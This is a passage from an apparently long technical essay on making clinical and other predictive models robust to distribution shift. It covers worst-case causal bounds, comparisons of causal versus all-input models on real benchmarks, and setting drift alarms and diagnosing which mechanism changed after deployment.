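The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how often each classifier followed colour when colour and shape pointed to different labels. The estimate assumes that the classifier reads the digits perfectly and that the worst rule reverses the colours. A classifier that follows colour in a share s of conflicts then has an error of 0.25 + 0.75 × s.

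| Classifier | Worst-case error | Conflicts in which it followed colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.95 | 93% |
| Distributionally robust training | 0.90 | 87% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.65 | 53% |
| Trained on greyscale images | 0.25 | 0% |

Once the colours reverse, ordinary training does worse than random guessing, which has an error of 0.5. Ordinary training minimises the average error at the sources, where colour is right for 85% of images and shape for only 75%, so following colour when they conflict gives a lower error there. After the reversal, a classifier that always followed colour would be wrong every time.

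Distributionally robust training minimises the error at whichever source is worse for the classifier. The resulting classifier still relies on colour, because at the worse source colour gives an error of 0.20 and shape gives 0.25. This training protects against mixtures of the two sources, in which colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of images, but not against a reversal, which is far outside that range.

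Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every source. It reduced reliance on colour but still did worse than guessing. Its published scores are much better because earlier tests used one fixed target, while Neural-TR constructs the hardest target it can.

### Training against the worst case

Jalaldoust and colleagues use the same search to train a classifier, a method they call Causal Robust Optimization (CRO). CRO alternates between finding a target on which the current classifier has high error and training a new classifier to minimise the highest error across all the targets found so far.

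On the coloured digits, CRO began with a random classifier, whose worst-case error was 0.5. In the first bad target, nearly all images with label 1 happened to be green. A classifier trained on that data learned to rely on green, so its worst-case error was close to 1, and the search then found a target where images with label 1 were mostly red. Colour did not help predict the label across both targets, so the next classifier used shape and reached a worst-case error of about 0.25.

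CRO stops when its search finds no target worse than the collected ones by more than a chosen margin. For discrete variables, Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that CRO always stops and that, with enough data, its worst-case risk is within that margin of the best possible. The proof assumes that each search finds the true worst case, so the problem with Neural-TR applies to CRO too.

The comparison with the other training methods is also uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because only CRO received a diagram showing that the colour rule could change. Anyone with that knowledge could have converted the images to greyscale and done equally well. CRO should be more useful when the unstable feature cannot be removed so cleanly, or when removing it would also discard stable information.

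### When the bounds are too wide

A bound can be correct but useless. In another simulation, Jalaldoust and colleagues tested three models that predict lung cancer from combinations of smoking, tar in the lungs and demographic factors. Only the mechanism for smoking could change, but a hidden cause affected both smoking and cancer. All three models had a worst-case mean squared error of about 0.4, which is worse than the 0.25 guaranteed by predicting a 50% chance of cancer for everybody.

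A simulation of Alzheimer's disease gave a similar result. Hidden factors such as diet affected both blood pressure and the disease, and the mechanism for blood pressure could change. In the worst case, models that used blood pressure did no better than chance, except, again, for one that relied on a symptom of the disease.

The bounds are wide because the method sets no limit on how much a hidden cause may reveal. In the drug example, the worst case required doctors to know exactly which patients would never have the complication and to treat only those patients. No real doctor could do this, but the diagram doesn't rule it out. Recording the hidden cause would help most. Otherwise, the analyst can add a source that shares another mechanism with the target, or make stronger assumptions, such as linear effects. Limiting how far prescribing may change, like the limits on δ in the previous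 section, would also narrow the bound, but only if the limit holds at the new hospital.

The method also requires a complete diagram, which is hard to draw for images or text. The coloured digits were an easy case because the researchers added the colour themselves.

Even wide bounds can rule out some actions. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use data from other settings to bound how well each possible action would work in a target setting. If the best possible result of one treatment is worse than the worst possible result of another, a hospital can drop the first without trying it.

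### What a few labelled cases add

A small number of target patients with known outcomes can bound the risk more tightly than a large amount of source data. In the drug example, the data from the two source hospitals left a worst-case error of 75%. Suppose the target hospital runs the model on 50 patients without acting on its predictions, and 10 of the predictions are wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is then about 11% to 33%. This interval applies only to the hospital as it is now, so it no longer bounds the risk if doctors there change how they prescribe.

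The causal bounds still help when there are very few labelled cases. In the example with the hidden cause, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim compared a predictor trained only on target data with one that was also constrained by the bounds from the sources. The bounds clearly improved predictions for small samples, but the advantage faded as the sample grew. With enough target data, the bounds add nothing because the remaining uncertainty already lies entirely within them.

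Without hidden causes, labelled cases can also show which mechanisms carry over, even when the graph is unknown. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim fit a predictor for every possible graph and set of shared mechanisms, then choose the one that does best on target cases held out from training. In simulations with 50,000 source records, this matched a method given the true structure after about 5 target cases if those cases included the intermediate variables, and after about 15 if they did not. When the outcome's mechanism was absent from the source, the method did no better than training on target data alone. Pooling all the data without checking did considerably worse.

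In another test, the target's steps formed Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The source contained each kind of step but never the whole algorithm. With 1,000 target cases, the method gave the correct divisor about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a predictor trained only on those cases.

Both tests used artificial data, and checking every possible structure takes a lot of computation. Three inputs already require up to 98 predictors, and the number grows quickly with more inputs. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim therefore also built a neural approximation, but it was less accurate and has no proven link to the full search. Their guarantees assume that every combination of values has some minimum probability at both sites, so they do not cover a hospital that never tests healthy patients.

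## Choosing between a stable model and a more accurate one

Once a hospital has estimated a model's worst-case risk, it can deploy the model as it is, restrict its use with a stated warning, replace it with a stable one, or collect more data. If the worst case is acceptable, the hospital can deploy the model as it is. Otherwise, the choice depends on how large a shift the hospital expects, how likely that shift is, and how much less accurate a stable model would be if no shift occurs.

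### How large and how likely

In the running example, we can calculate how much accuracy a stable model gives up. Untested patients have no laboratory result, so we can infer how informative temperature is from the model's error rates for them (10% for the healthy, 60% for the sick). If temperatures follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, the average temperature of sick patients is about one standard deviation higher than that of healthy patients. A model that used only temperature would be wrong for 30% of patients under any testing policy. A surgery model, which uses temperature and any test result but ignores the decision to test, would be wrong for 30% of untested patients and 24% of tested ones.

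| Testing policy | Ordinary model | Surgery model | Temperature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.304 |
| Uniform cut: 5% of healthy and 27% of sick patients tested | 0.301 | 0.293 | 0.304 |
| Rates swapped: 73% of healthy and 27% of sick patients tested | 0.369 | 0.270 | 0.304 |
| Every healthy patient tested, no sick ones | 0.450 | 0.270 | 0.304 |

Compared with the ordinary model, the surgery model's error is about 4 percentage points higher at a hospital like the first one and about 10 points lower at a hospital with the rates swapped. If those are the only two possibilities, the ordinary model has the lower expected error unless the chance of a swap is above 28%. The break-even chance is 83% for the uniform cut, where the surgery model barely reduces error after a swap, and 18% for the policy in the last row.

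Expected error is a reasonable guide for a developer who cares about total mistakes across many hospitals. But it serves poorly the one hospital where the model misdiagnoses 45% of patients, which would want the developer to have considered the worst case.

Butler and colleagues argue for stable predictors in healthcare because several mechanisms usually change together there. That is a good reason to expect shifts, but a stable predictor protects only against changes in the mechanisms that someone marked as subject to change. In the linear example, a new treatment harmed the cause-only model more than the one that also used test orders.

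### One hundred testing policies

Subbaswamy and colleagues measured the trade-off in their 2022 paper, using the emergency department records from their sepsis study. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts lactate test orders from sepsis and demographics. They then replaced its coefficient for sepsis with each of 100 values from −6 to 8 and reweighted held-out patients to imitate the resulting test-ordering policy. At negative values, doctors are more likely to test a patient without sepsis than a similar patient with it.

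They compared four models, all logistic regressions:

- **The unstable model** uses every input in the ordinary way.
- **The level 1 model** drops the lactate results and the test order.
- **The interventional model** (level 2) is the surgery estimator.
- **The counterfactual model** (level 3) prepares for the most harmful policy. Its training alternates between finding a policy that raises the model's error and adjusting the model to lower it.

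The researchers trained the models with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The counterfactual model had the best worst-case score, and its score hardly changed across policies. But its worst-case score was only slightly better than the interventional model's, and the interventional model, unlike the counterfactual one, improved when doctors tested sepsis patients more readily. They concluded that the interventional model might be preferable on average.

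The unstable model did worse than all three stable ones when the coefficient was below 1, where a test order is at best a weak sign of sepsis.

The ranking changed when the same models were scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what actually happened. The counterfactual model no longer had the best worst case and did worse than the interventional model.

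The experiment shows what happens when the assumed graph is right and only test ordering changes, because the researchers generated every shift that way. It is weaker evidence about which model a typical hospital would prefer. A coefficient of 8 makes the odds of a test about 3,000 times as high for a patient with sepsis as for a similar patient without it, and few hospitals can order tests that selectively. An average over the 100 policies would give such an extreme policy as much weight as an ordinary one.

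### Why the best worst case depends on the loss

The theory behind the counterfactual model treats the choice as a game. A developer picks a policy B to train for, and an opponent then picks the policy Q at the new hospital. Let h_B be the best possible predictor under policy B. For classification with a bounded loss, Subbaswamy and colleagues use an existing theorem from game theory to show that the game has a solution B*, which satisfies

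B* = arg min over B of [max over Q of risk_Q(h_B)] = arg max over Q of [min over B of risk_Q(h_B)].

The right-hand side describes the policy whose best predictor has the highest risk, so the developer should train for that policy.

This works if the resulting model has the same risk under every policy. No other model can have lower risk under B*, so no other model can have a lower worst-case risk. This is why the researchers found the counterfactual model's nearly constant score encouraging.

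Surgery gives the predictor one would get by training under a policy that sets the unstable variable to each value equally often, whatever its causes. This is not always the hardest policy. The paper's appendix shows this with three yes-or-no variables, which we can turn into a medical example.

Half of patients have a bacterial infection and half a viral one. Doctors give each patient either an antibiotic or an antiviral. Half of the patients who get the right drug recover overnight, and nobody who gets the wrong drug does. A model predicts the type of infection from the drug and whether the patient recovered overnight. Only the prescribing policy can change.

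A patient who recovered must have had the right drug, so the model is uncertain only about patients who are still ill. If doctors choose correctly for a share a of all patients, the chance that a patient who is still ill had the right drug is

(a/2) / (a/2 + 1 − a) = a / (2 − a).

Surgery assumes that doctors choose at random, so a = 0.5 and the chance is 33%. The hardest policy under the Brier score has a = 2 − √2, or about 0.586, which gives a chance of 41%. The table also includes an ordinary model from a hospital where doctors are right 90% of the time, and a model with no inputs, which is the only stable choice at level 1.

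| Model | Chance it gives that a patient who is still ill had the right drug | Brier score, doctors always right | Brier score, doctors always wrong | Worst log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 0.017 | 0.669 | 1.70 |
| No inputs | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| Surgery | 33% | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.55 |
| Best worst case, Brier score | 41% | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.53 |
| Best worst case, log loss | 38% | 0.191 | 0.146 | 0.48 |

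At 41%, the average loss is the same at both extremes. If doctors are always right, half the patients are still ill and each has a squared error of (1 − 0.414)², for an average of 0.172. If doctors are always wrong, everyone is still ill and each has a squared error of 0.414², which is also 0.172. Log loss weighs the two mistakes differently, so the averages are equal at 38% instead. The theorem also requires a bounded loss. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but log loss is infinite when a model gives a probability of 0 to something that happens. Log loss does have a best worst case in this example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

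Surgery does better on average here, as it may have in the sepsis experiment. If every value of a from 0 to 1 is equally likely, its average Brier score is 0.167, compared with 0.172 for the model with the best worst-case performance.

When only one mechanism changes, the risk of a fixed model is a linear function of that mechanism, so the best model on average is the one trained for the average policy. A developer who expects doctors to be right 80% of the time on average across the hospitals that will use the model should train for a = 0.8, which gives a chance of 67%. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that it is difficult to know what the average environment looks like.

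### Sixteen tasks on real data

In these examples a stable model does better because a spurious link weakens or reverses. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, looked for a similar advantage in real data and didn't find one. They used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was divided into domains, such as groups of people or places, so they could train models on some domains and test them on another.

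They sorted the inputs using published research and, for some medical tasks, an expert's advice. They counted an input as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider set, "arguably causal", added inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome might also affect them. For diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causal, obesity and diet as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning an effect of the disease.

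They then trained about 42,000 models, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for dataset shift.

- In all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, up to error bars. The arguably causal set came second and the causal set last.
- The drop in accuracy between domains was significantly smaller with all inputs than with causal ones in 7 tasks. Between all inputs and arguably causal ones, it was indistinguishable in 15.
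- In the five tasks with anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain every time.
- Invariant risk minimisation and four other causal methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs, in the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them.

The qualifier "up to error bars" matters because some of these differences are too small to rule out a tie. Even so, it is striking that the causal inputs showed no clear advantage on any of the 16 tasks.

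The result is stronger evidence against the rule "use only causes" than against stable models. The causal models often used very few of the available inputs, with only 5 of 7,491 for predicting death in hospital and 5 of 40 for predicting sepsis. In 7 tasks, they often did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. A model built from a selection diagram would keep many of the discarded inputs, such as stable symptoms. Nastl and Hardt didn't test such a model, so their study can't show how well one would have done.

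*CAFE* (2026) provides more recent evidence in favor of using a causal graph. Its method uses an approximate graph to guide how it builds new inputs, without forbidding the others. When the data moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018, the method kept 91% to 95% of its original performance. In two of those three shifts, a method that built inputs from correlations alone did worse than using the raw inputs. This suggests that a graph can help as a guide even where a strict ban on non-causal inputs hurts, though the study compared ways of building inputs and did not test using all inputs against using only causes.

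### Do the benchmarks contain harmful reversals?

One reply to Nastl and Hardt is that standard test datasets rarely include the shifts that stable models protect against. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) study a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that do better in the training domain also do better in the new one. They prove that this pattern disappears when a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, yet most of the leading datasets they audited still show it. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a dataset is a useful test only if the non-causal link reverses in the new domain or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

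The linear example shows why a small change isn't enough. Suppose three models give the test orders a weight of 0, 0.25 or 0.5 and give the remaining weight to the infection level. The table lists their mean squared errors.

| Weight on test orders | Training (g = 1) | Link slightly weaker (g = 0.7) | Link gone (g = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.50 |

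The model that relies most on the spurious feature still ranks first at g = 0.7, but the ranking reverses at g = 0. A researcher who tested only at g = 0.7 would conclude that relying on the feature is harmless.

However, this may not explain Nastl and Hardt's results. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets and one collection of online comments, while Nastl and Hardt used tables of survey answers and health records. Some of the shifts in their data may also have been strong. In two of the five tasks with anti-causal inputs, models that used only those inputs did extremely badly in the new domain, yet adding the same inputs to the causal ones still helped. But a change in how common the outcome was could also explain those bad scores.

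Harmful reversals may also affect only some of the people in a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which accuracy on the line fails. A search for such groups is likely to find some, so the more telling findings are that the groups sometimes made up over half of the test set and that, within them, higher accuracy in training predicted lower accuracy in the new domain.

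Nastl and Hardt accept that their findings challenge the assumption that the theory's conditions usually hold, not the theory itself. In their simulations, models using causal inputs predicted better once the shift was strong. They suggest the pneumonia data behind the asthma example as a real case where causal methods might help, but they say it is up to advocates of such methods to find more.

### Missing and misclassified causes

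Another reply is that the causal sets were wrong or incomplete. To address the possibility that they were wrong, Nastl and Hardt removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of inputs per task. Almost nothing beat using all the inputs. The exception was a task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where dropping the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in the new domain. Since that skill is almost certainly a cause, the exception doesn't support using only causal inputs. However, 25 inputs give over 33 million possible sets, so a random search of 500 could easily miss a good one.

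Unmeasured causes are a more convincing explanation. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that environments often differ in hidden causes that affect both the inputs and the outcome. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and the outcome being predicted, which is whether someone receives food stamps. An input that doesn't cause the outcome can then improve the prediction by carrying information about the hidden cause.

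The linear example shows a simple version of this if the noise in organ damage includes an unrecorded cause, such as frailty. Suppose patients at a new hospital are frailer, which raises average organ damage by 2 for any given level of infection. The cause-only model captures none of this increase, so its mean squared error rises from 1 to 5. The full model's error rises only from 0.5 to 1.5, because doctors respond to the extra damage by ordering more tests.

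Reddy and colleagues also repeated the comparison of input sets on tabular benchmarks. A tree ensemble averaged 69.9% accuracy in new domains with causal inputs, 76.7% with arguably causal inputs and 77.0% with all inputs. For three of the four other methods, accuracy was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points higher with the arguably causal inputs than with all inputs. The large loss therefore came from using only the few certain causes, and using a broader causal set reduced accuracy little or not at all.

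A cause-only model has no protection against shifts in P(Y | X), so it matters a great deal how often they occur in such data. Reddy and colleagues report these shifts in all eight datasets they examined, but their estimates are hard to trust because seven of them exceed the mathematical maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who suggest collecting extra variables that make the relation between inputs and outcome steadier.

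The causal inputs performed worse because some causes were unmeasured. A hospital choosing a model will usually have the same gaps in its records, so this explanation doesn't justify choosing a cause-only model. It supports marking the outcome's mechanism as unstable when an important cause is missing, and then keeping inputs that track that cause.

### What average accuracy can tell a hospital

Accuracy in one new domain per task doesn't show how a model would do in the worst case. A model can do well in Texas and still fail at a hospital that tests the wrong patients.

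But the 16 tasks are still evidence about how likely harmful shifts are, and the original decision depended partly on that likelihood. Suppose causal inputs clearly win in a fixed share of real deployments, and the tasks are independent random draws from those deployments. Finding no wins in 16 draws is then compatible, at the 95% level, with a share of up to 17%. In the running example, the surgery model was worth using only if the chance of a harmful policy exceeded a threshold that ranged from 18% to 83%, depending on the policy. A developer who knows nothing specific about the new hospitals and cares about average error should therefore lean towards using all the inputs.

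The calculation is rough because the tasks are neither independent nor a random sample, and few resemble a change in hospital policy. Developers should rely on specific knowledge instead when they have it. For example, if they know that one customer tests every patient on arrival, the share of benchmark tasks in which a link reversed is irrelevant.

### Warnings and further data

A stated warning lets a hospital use a model where it works and avoid it elsewhere. Suppose users in the running example accept an error rate of up to 0.28. If half the patients are sick, the ordinary model meets this limit when

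share of sick patients tested ≥ 0.35 + half the share of healthy patients tested.

Hospital B, from the background section, tests 45% of its sick patients and 27% of its healthy ones, which falls short of the 48.5% it needs. To check this, a hospital must link past test orders to final diagnoses and see how often it tests sick and healthy patients.

The warning for the surgery model can be simpler, because that model meets the limit wherever doctors test at least 35.3% of patients, whoever those patients are. Hospital B tests 36% and just passes. A stable model can therefore be worth having even when its average error is higher, because a hospital can use its overall testing rate to check whether the model is safe to use. Below 35.3%, the ordinary model may still be acceptable if doctors choose well whom to test. For example, a hospital that tests 40% of its sick patients and none of its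 healthy ones tests only 20% of all patients, but the ordinary model's error rate there is 0.27.

The remaining option is to collect more data, ideally from places with different policies. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) illustrates the benefit with coloured digits. Standard methods did well where colour indicated the right label and failed where that link was reversed. Adding another domain with the usual link left a large gap between typical and worst accuracy, but adding one with the link reversed made the gap much smaller.

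Given labelled cases from the new hospital, the obvious way to choose between two finished models is to keep whichever makes fewer mistakes on those cases. Kostin and colleagues warn that this can use more cases than necessary. In linear regression, halving the difference in risk between the models may quadruple the number of cases needed, instead of doubling it. Their procedure first discards any model that does much worse than one trained on the new cases alone, so old data can't make matters worse. It then repeatedly combines the remaining models and drops those too far from the combination.

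They also prove that, in linear causal models, large shifts produce large differences in risk between the candidates. A hospital therefore needs the fewest labelled cases to choose between them when the wrong choice would do the most harm. If hundreds of cases can't separate the candidates, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

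## Using the analysis to interpret drift alarms

After deployment, a hospital may wait weeks for confirmed diagnoses, but it knows at once how many tests its doctors order. Monitoring software therefore usually compares the model's recent inputs with its training data and raises an alarm when they differ. A drift alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not that the model has become less accurate. The pre-deployment analysis helps because it estimates how much each change would raise the risk.

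### Setting the alarm levels

A monitoring plan tracks recorded variables that would shift if a mechanism with a high worst-case risk changed. Suppose the hospital in the running example sees 400 patients a week, half of them sick. Its doctors normally test 50% of patients, and it accepts an error rate of up to 0.28.

A fall in test orders is more dangerous than a rise. If doctors cut testing uniformly, the error rate reaches 0.28 only when they test 23% of patients. If they cut testing only among the sick, as at hospital B, it reaches 0.28 when they still test 37.7% of patients. The software can't identify who is sick, so the hospital should plan for a cut among the sick. The weekly testing rate also varies by chance, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. An alarm set at 42.5%, two standard errors above 37.7%, would catch a fall to 37.7% in about 98% of weeks. If nothing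 had changed, it would go off about once in 14 years.

A uniform rise in testing never pushes the error rate above 0.25, so the hospital can log it without raising an alarm. But if all the extra tests go to healthy patients, the error rate reaches 0.28 when doctors test 75% of all patients. Allowing for chance again, someone should check who is getting the extra tests once the testing rate passes 70%.

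The average temperature roughly indicates what share of patients are sick. If only the prevalence changes, the error rate reaches 0.28 when 82% of patients are sick. That prevalence would raise the average temperature by about 0.32 standard deviations.

| Weekly figure | Direction | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients tested | Falls | Alarm at 42.5% |
| Share of patients tested | Rises | Log up to 70%, then check who gets the extra tests |
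| Average temperature | Rises | Alarm at 0.2 standard deviations above normal |
| Average temperature | Falls | Log, since the model makes fewer errors when the disease is rarer |

These levels concern the error rate. A hospital that relies on the predicted probabilities themselves would also want an alarm for a fall in prevalence, because the probabilities would then be too high.

Separate alarms can miss harmful combinations of changes. Suppose 73% of patients are sick and doctors also test less often (δ = −0.8). The error rate is then 0.312, but the testing alarm doesn't go off because doctors test 44% of patients, and the prevalence is well below the 82% that would be dangerous by itself.

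### Estimating the error rate without diagnoses

The hospital can catch such combinations by estimating the error rate itself. If it rescales temperature so that healthy patients average 0 and sick patients average 1, the average temperature of all patients is the share who are sick, and the average among tested patients is the share of tested patients who are sick.

| | Share tested | Average temperature, all patients | Average temperature, tested patients | Error rate |
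|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 50% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.231 |
| Hospital A (disease rarer) | 36% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.185 |
| Hospital B (fewer sick patients tested) | 36% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.287 |
| Testing rates swapped | 50% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.369 |

At hospital B, tested sick patients make up 0.36 × 0.63, or about 22.5%, of all patients. Since half of all patients are sick, doctors must be testing 45% of the sick patients. The same calculation shows that they test 27% of the healthy ones. Combining these testing rates with the four known error rates gives an overall error rate of 0.287, without any confirmed diagnoses. With 400 patients, the margin of error is about ±0.04, roughly what the hospital would get by checking every prediction against a diagnosis.

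Temperature distinguishes all three of these changes, which the testing rate alone cannot do, but only while temperature's own mechanism stays the same. If new thermometers read 0.1 too high, the estimated error rate at the training hospital rises from 0.231 to about 0.25, although nothing has happened to the model. If they read 0.3 too high, the estimated share of tested patients who are sick is 103%, which is impossible and so reveals the fault. Laboratory results give a second estimate of this share. If the two estimates differ, the hospital should check its equipment.

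Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar real case in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. They studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector compares the distribution of the model's outputs between periods or places, so it needs no labels. At one hospital, it detected declines in the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. The model did worse in several groups of patients after these declines. Among patients with nervous system diseases, for instance, its AUROC dropped by 0.26 after the decline in BNP tests. Because the study compared periods, other changes may have contributed.

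The same detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin assay. A long monitoring window can average away the effect of a short emergency. The detector also found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but a rolling 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

### The same alarm from different causes

The temperature calculation worked because we knew which mechanisms could change. Without that knowledge, a method for estimating performance can make matters worse. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because a table join fails and the software fills in zeros for users it cannot match to their listening records.

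An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose 20% of users are inactive, and 50% of inactive users leave, compared with 5% of active ones, so 14% leave overall. Then suppose the share of users with zero recorded activity jumps to 60%. If these users have really stopped listening, 32% of all users will leave. If instead a failed join has set recorded activity to zero for half the users, the share is also 60%, but still only 14% of all users will leave, and the rate among those with a recorded zero falls from 50% to 20%.

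Leest and colleagues simulated both changes on real data and tested two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which is high only if the model flags most of the users who leave and few of those who stay. Importance weighting assumes that users with the same recorded inputs are as likely to leave as before. Optimal transport pairs each new record with a similar labelled old one and assumes that the recorded values changed while the outcome stayed the same. The table shows each estimate's average distance from the true score.

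| Simulated change | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption matched the cause. Otherwise, it did worse than assuming no change. When both changes happened together, assuming no change worked better than either method.

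Their own method uses records that the software already keeps, such as whether each join succeeded and how old each table is. It reproduces the fault on older, labelled data, then reweights that data to match the current users, using inputs that the fault did not affect. On the churn data, when values were missing and the users had changed, its estimates of the F1 score were off by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting and 0.16 for optimal transport. The main experiments gave the method a correct list of faults, which an engineer may not have. In another test, with four simultaneous faults, the estimates got worse as more of the faults went unidentified.

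They also followed the churn model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults and labels that arrived after 37 days. The size of an alarm was a poor guide to what needed fixing. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little. A less conspicuous change in how the software coded payment methods was doing more damage. In week 12, restoring an out-of-date activity table would have lowered the F1 score.

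In the running example, a software fault similar to the failed join might delete half of all test orders, with their results, before they reach the model. Recorded testing would fall to 25% and the error rate would rise to 0.290, because the model would treat the affected patients as untested. A uniform cut in actual testing to 25% gives a similar error rate, 0.276. But the hospital should repair the software if there is a fault, whereas after a real cut it may need to stop relying on the model if testing falls further.

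Temperature can help distinguish lost orders from a cut in testing. If orders are lost at random, sick patients still account for 73% of recorded tests. A uniform cut in testing raises that share to 83%, because doctors keep testing the patients who seem most ill. Telling these figures apart would take about five weeks of data, but comparing the model's records with the laboratory's own count of tests would identify the cause the same day.

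### Locating the mechanism that changed

A small labelled sample from the new setting allows a more systematic search. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, test each variable in a causal graph as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell the old and new settings apart using only the variable's direct causes.
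2. Use its predictions to weight the patients so that those causes have the same distribution in both settings.
3. Compare the variable's weighted average between the settings. A significant difference suggests that its mechanism has changed.

When they compared random halves of the same data, the test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended.

They applied it to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. In the American data it was developed on, its accuracy differed by at most about 1 percentage point between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was nearly 13 points. The tests found changes in all three parts of the graph. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even after adjusting for condition, age and sex.

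Their other model predicts long stays in intensive care. The tests found differences between general and cardiac units at one Boston hospital in patients' ages, sex, other illnesses and treatments. The reason for admission probably drove many of these differences, but the model did not include it. These are only two cases, but they support Butler and colleagues' view that several mechanisms often change together in medicine. An analyst who finds one changed mechanism should therefore check for others.

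The tests found no significant change in laboratory results and vital signs, or in length of stay, given their causes. Schrouff and colleagues warn that such a result does not prove stability, because the test can miss a real change when the sample is small. The test also compares only averages, so it could miss a change in spread.

Checking whether the outcome's mechanism has changed requires outcomes from the new setting. In the running example, so does checking the mechanism for test orders, because the disease directly causes them. Detecting a large change takes few labels. With 100 confirmed sick patients, the hospital could estimate the share tested to within about 10 percentage points, enough to tell hospital B's 45% from the original 73%.

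The causal system maps that Leest and colleagues proposed in 2025 give an order in which to search for faults inside the software. A map has three kinds of view. One shows how data pass from the pipeline to the model and then to the decisions based on it, which helps identify the team responsible. Another shows the inside of a single subsystem, including settings such as the model version or the age of a table. The third covers the outside world.

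If recorded testing fell in the running example, an analyst would first find out whether the fall began in the data pipeline or later, then look for a faulty component there. If the pipeline seemed sound, she would look for causes outside it, such as a new testing guideline. The search can end without an answer if the variable has changed but none of its known causes has. Leest and colleagues explicitly include this outcome because a hidden fault can look like an unrecorded event outside the pipeline. The maps are a proposal, and the paper does not measure how often they lead to the right cause.

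### Dividing the blame for a drop in performance

Once labels arrive, the hospital can estimate how much each mechanism contributed to the change. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) explains a change in a variable's distribution by replacing old mechanisms in a causal graph with new ones. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply the idea to changes in a model's performance. The effect of replacing one mechanism can depend on which others have already been replaced, so they average it over every possible order of replacement. This average is the mechanism's Shapley value, a measure from game theory.

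In the earlier case, 73% of patients are sick and doctors cut testing by δ = −1. Together, these two changes raise the error rate by 0.095, and the table divides this increase between them.

| Order of replacement | Increase due to prevalence | Increase due to testing |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence first | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| Testing first | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| Average | 0.050 | 0.045 |

The averages add up to the whole increase, but they do not measure the effect of a repair. Restoring the old testing policy while 73% of patients are sick would lower the error rate by 0.059, not 0.045.

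Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients from the South. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this to a difference in age. Adding older patients to the training data then improved the model's performance in the South by 10.8%. The researchers had created part of the age difference by removing older patients from the original training data, so they knew age should account for some of the increase.

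The method needs labelled data from both settings, a correct graph and a record of every variable in it. Zhang and colleagues show how much the method depends on the direction of the graph's arrows, using a linear model that predicts Y from X. If X causes Y and the average of X rises, the model's error can increase by exactly as much as when Y causes X and the average of Y rises. A different mechanism is responsible for the increase in each case.

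Before labels arrive, a hospital can at least find out why the model's predictions have changed. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes a change in the average prediction to changes in the sizes of easily described groups, without labels or a causal graph. In one example, a model's average predicted chance that a breast tumour was malignant fell by 25 percentage points, mostly because there were more cases with a low score for one feature of the cell nuclei. The method explains the fall but does not show whether the new predictions are correct.

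### Changes that no input reveals

The outcome's mechanism can change while every input looks the same. In the linear example, the new antibiotic doubled the cause-only model's error but did not change that model's only input, the amount of infection on arrival, so no drift alarm could go off.

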